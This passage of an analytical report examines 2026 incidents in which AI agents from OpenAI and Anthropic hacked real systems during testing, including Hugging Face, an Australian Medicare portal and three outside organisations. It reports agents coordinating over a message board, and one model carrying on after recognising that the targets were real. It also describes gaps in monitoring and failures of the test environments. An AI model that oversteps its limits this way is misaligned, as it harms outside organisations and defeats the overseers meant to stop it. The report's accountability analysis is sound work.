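| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving internal accounts | Security staff | They stopped the test and, on 20 July, found the link to Hugging Face |

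The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't know about it until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the team in May and the on-call responders in June knew that agents were using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not. Those leaders closed the security holes they had found but didn't realise that agents with separate tasks had been working together. If someone had compared the three warnings, the case for keeping the test switched off would have been much stronger. OpenAI now promises "clear visibility and ownership" for concerns of this kind, which suggests that ownership hadn't been clear before.

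The decision on 27 June is harder to explain. The responders investigated the alert and correctly traced its source, so they weren't ignoring their duty. They may have struggled to tell alarming behaviour from the behaviour a hacking test is meant to produce, especially if they had no written standard for when to stop. OpenAI hasn't given their reasons and says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals, some of which "should have triggered an earlier response".

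OpenAI also had better monitoring software that it wasn't using in these evaluations. The software already checked the written reasoning of OpenAI's models in most internal coding work and many training runs. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using hindsight from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the software would catch a different one. An earlier alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

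The most important remedy is that, after the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to prove that stopping is necessary. In June, staff who were unsure could let the test run. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the alert, much as the insurer's payment software stops accepting the claims tool's recommendations.

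OpenAI says it will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident. But much of the August plan described future steps, and OpenAI didn't report a drill showing that responders keep to the 30 minutes.

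Outsiders have verified only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the models had done, but OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, though it is still fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company. More may come out through the courts, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states asked it to preserve documents.

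### Anthropic and a test environment that nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found six in which a model had reached the internet and gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected. In the most serious case, the model accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

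The neglected duty was to make sure that the test machines had no internet connection. Anthropic shared the work with Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and doesn't say which of them should have checked. The statement in the instructions was not a control, since it couldn't disconnect the machines. It also made matters worse, because the models mostly assumed that the real companies they found were part of the exercise.

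Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have tested the connections beforehand, watched the logs during the tests, or read more of the transcripts afterwards. Reading the transcripts would have taken a great deal of work, because a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Testing the connections before the first run would have taken far less work.

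The earliest incidents took place in April, so they went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, identified the incidents on 24 July, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic says it will monitor test transcripts continuously and examine its vendors more rigorously. It is also planning its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sound way to assign a duty that neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular had carried out. Irregular can still do the checking, but Anthropic is accountable for making sure it happens.

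Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models' alignment. That reasonably explains how the models got online, but it is less convincing about what happened next. In the four runs against one organisation, the model recognised that the system was real and carried on. Better checks on the internet connection would have prevented all three incidents, but Anthropic also needs models that stop when a check has failed.

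### How Australia learned about the Medicare portal

OpenAI then reviewed other activity by its models and discovered another incident on 11 August. On 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicine for an internal test had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

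The harm was small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". But when OpenAI first found the activity, it couldn't be sure the harm was small, and the agency couldn't investigate because it didn't know about the breach.

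OpenAI had a duty to tell Services Australia promptly, but it took 30 days to email the agency, and it used an inbox that researchers use to report security weaknesses. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained about both the delay and the inbox. The delay was the bigger problem, because Services Australia read the message, reviewed it and alerted Australia's cyber intelligence agency within five days, so a better address could have saved five days at most.

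OpenAI said it spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, although checking first helps avoid false alarms that waste other people's time. Halfway through the 30 days, on 26 August, OpenAI published its plan to clarify who decides when to notify affected outsiders. Either the new arrangements weren't yet working or they allowed a wait of another 15 days.

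Most of the time between the break-in and the email had passed before OpenAI knew about it. The three incidents compare like this:

| Incident | Began | Days until the developer found it | Further days until it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 | 0 |
| Anthropic's tests | April | 85 to 114, for the earliest | 3 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 54 | 30 |

Hugging Face had already found the break-in on its own by the time OpenAI called. In all three cases, finding the problem took longer than reporting it, so a strict notification deadline would have shortened only the smaller part of the delay. Such a deadline also has to start at a definite moment, because if it starts when a company has "confirmed" an incident, staff can postpone it by continuing to investigate.

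Services Australia had failed in a duty of its own by not noticing an intruder in its portal. Albanese said the investigation would also cover why the agency missed the intruder, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI incidents, and the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected site.

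The agency's own record on notification is poor. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency reported 117 of them 50 days or more after learning of them, and an internal audit had pointed out the problem in 2023. The cases aren't equivalent, because those breaches fell under a formal reporting scheme and the Medicare incident is not known to have exposed any personal data. Still, the comparison makes 30 days look less unusual and shows that slow notification isn't limited to AI companies.

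### Why the duties failed

Most of these cases involve more than one of the three ways in which a duty can fail:

| Case | Nobody held it | The holder lacked the means | The holder didn't do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian tax office | Accountability for models was sometimes unclear | Staff had no procedure for monitoring models | Ethics assessments were missing for 74% of models |
| Dutch government | – | Agencies had no common set of basic requirements before 2021 | Agencies hadn't properly assessed about half of their systems in 2024 |
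| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Nobody clearly had the job of connecting the warnings | Leaders on 5 July didn't know what colleagues had seen | – |
| Anthropic's tests | Neither company made sure the machines were offline | – | Neither reviewed logs and transcripts thoroughly enough |
| Medicare notification | It may have been unclear who decided when to notify | – | OpenAI waited 30 days |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The Dutch agencies may have skipped their assessments or never assigned them to anyone. The on-call responders at OpenAI are especially hard to place because they did their job but reached the wrong answer. They belong in the middle column if they lacked a clear standard or didn't know what another team had seen in May, and that seems the most likely explanation.

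This evidence suggests that people neglect duties they know about less often than one might expect. Warnings and bonuses would not have helped much when leaders never heard about the message board, or when two companies misunderstood each other. Naming one owner and passing on what colleagues already knew would have helped more. But most of what is known about causes comes from the organisations themselves, and a company would rather admit to an unclear process than to an employee who ignored an alarm. Auditors also tend to find missing roles and procedures because they look for written ones.

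The two AI developers also made the same mistake about where to put their controls. Both ran their hacking tests without the safeguards that protect their public products, because they wanted to measure what the models could do and believed the tests were isolated. Anthropic now says that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". OpenAI left its reasoning monitors off the tests in which it had loosened other safeguards. An organisation that relaxes one control because it trusts another should check the second more often, and neither company did this well enough.

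### The failures that become public

These cases can't show how often mechanisms fail, because failures are much more likely to become public than prevented harms. If a reviewer at the tax office had blocked a biased model, it probably wouldn't have made the news. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception, and it became news partly because the company had already planned the release.

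The resulting distortion can be large. Suppose that companies propose 1,000 unsafe launches and their approval gates stop 900 of them. If half of the 100 launches that get through become public, but only 1% of the stopped ones do, outsiders will hear about 50 failures and nine successes. They could conclude that the gates fail about 85% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The insurer can avoid this mistake about its own gate by recording the launches it stops, with the reason, as carefully as it records incidents.

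Failures can also stay hidden. The first break-in became public because Hugging Face noticed and announced it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Australia learned about its portal from OpenAI. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A developer that has never searched its old test records has no such incidents to report, so its record looks better to outsiders than that of a developer that searched and published what it found.
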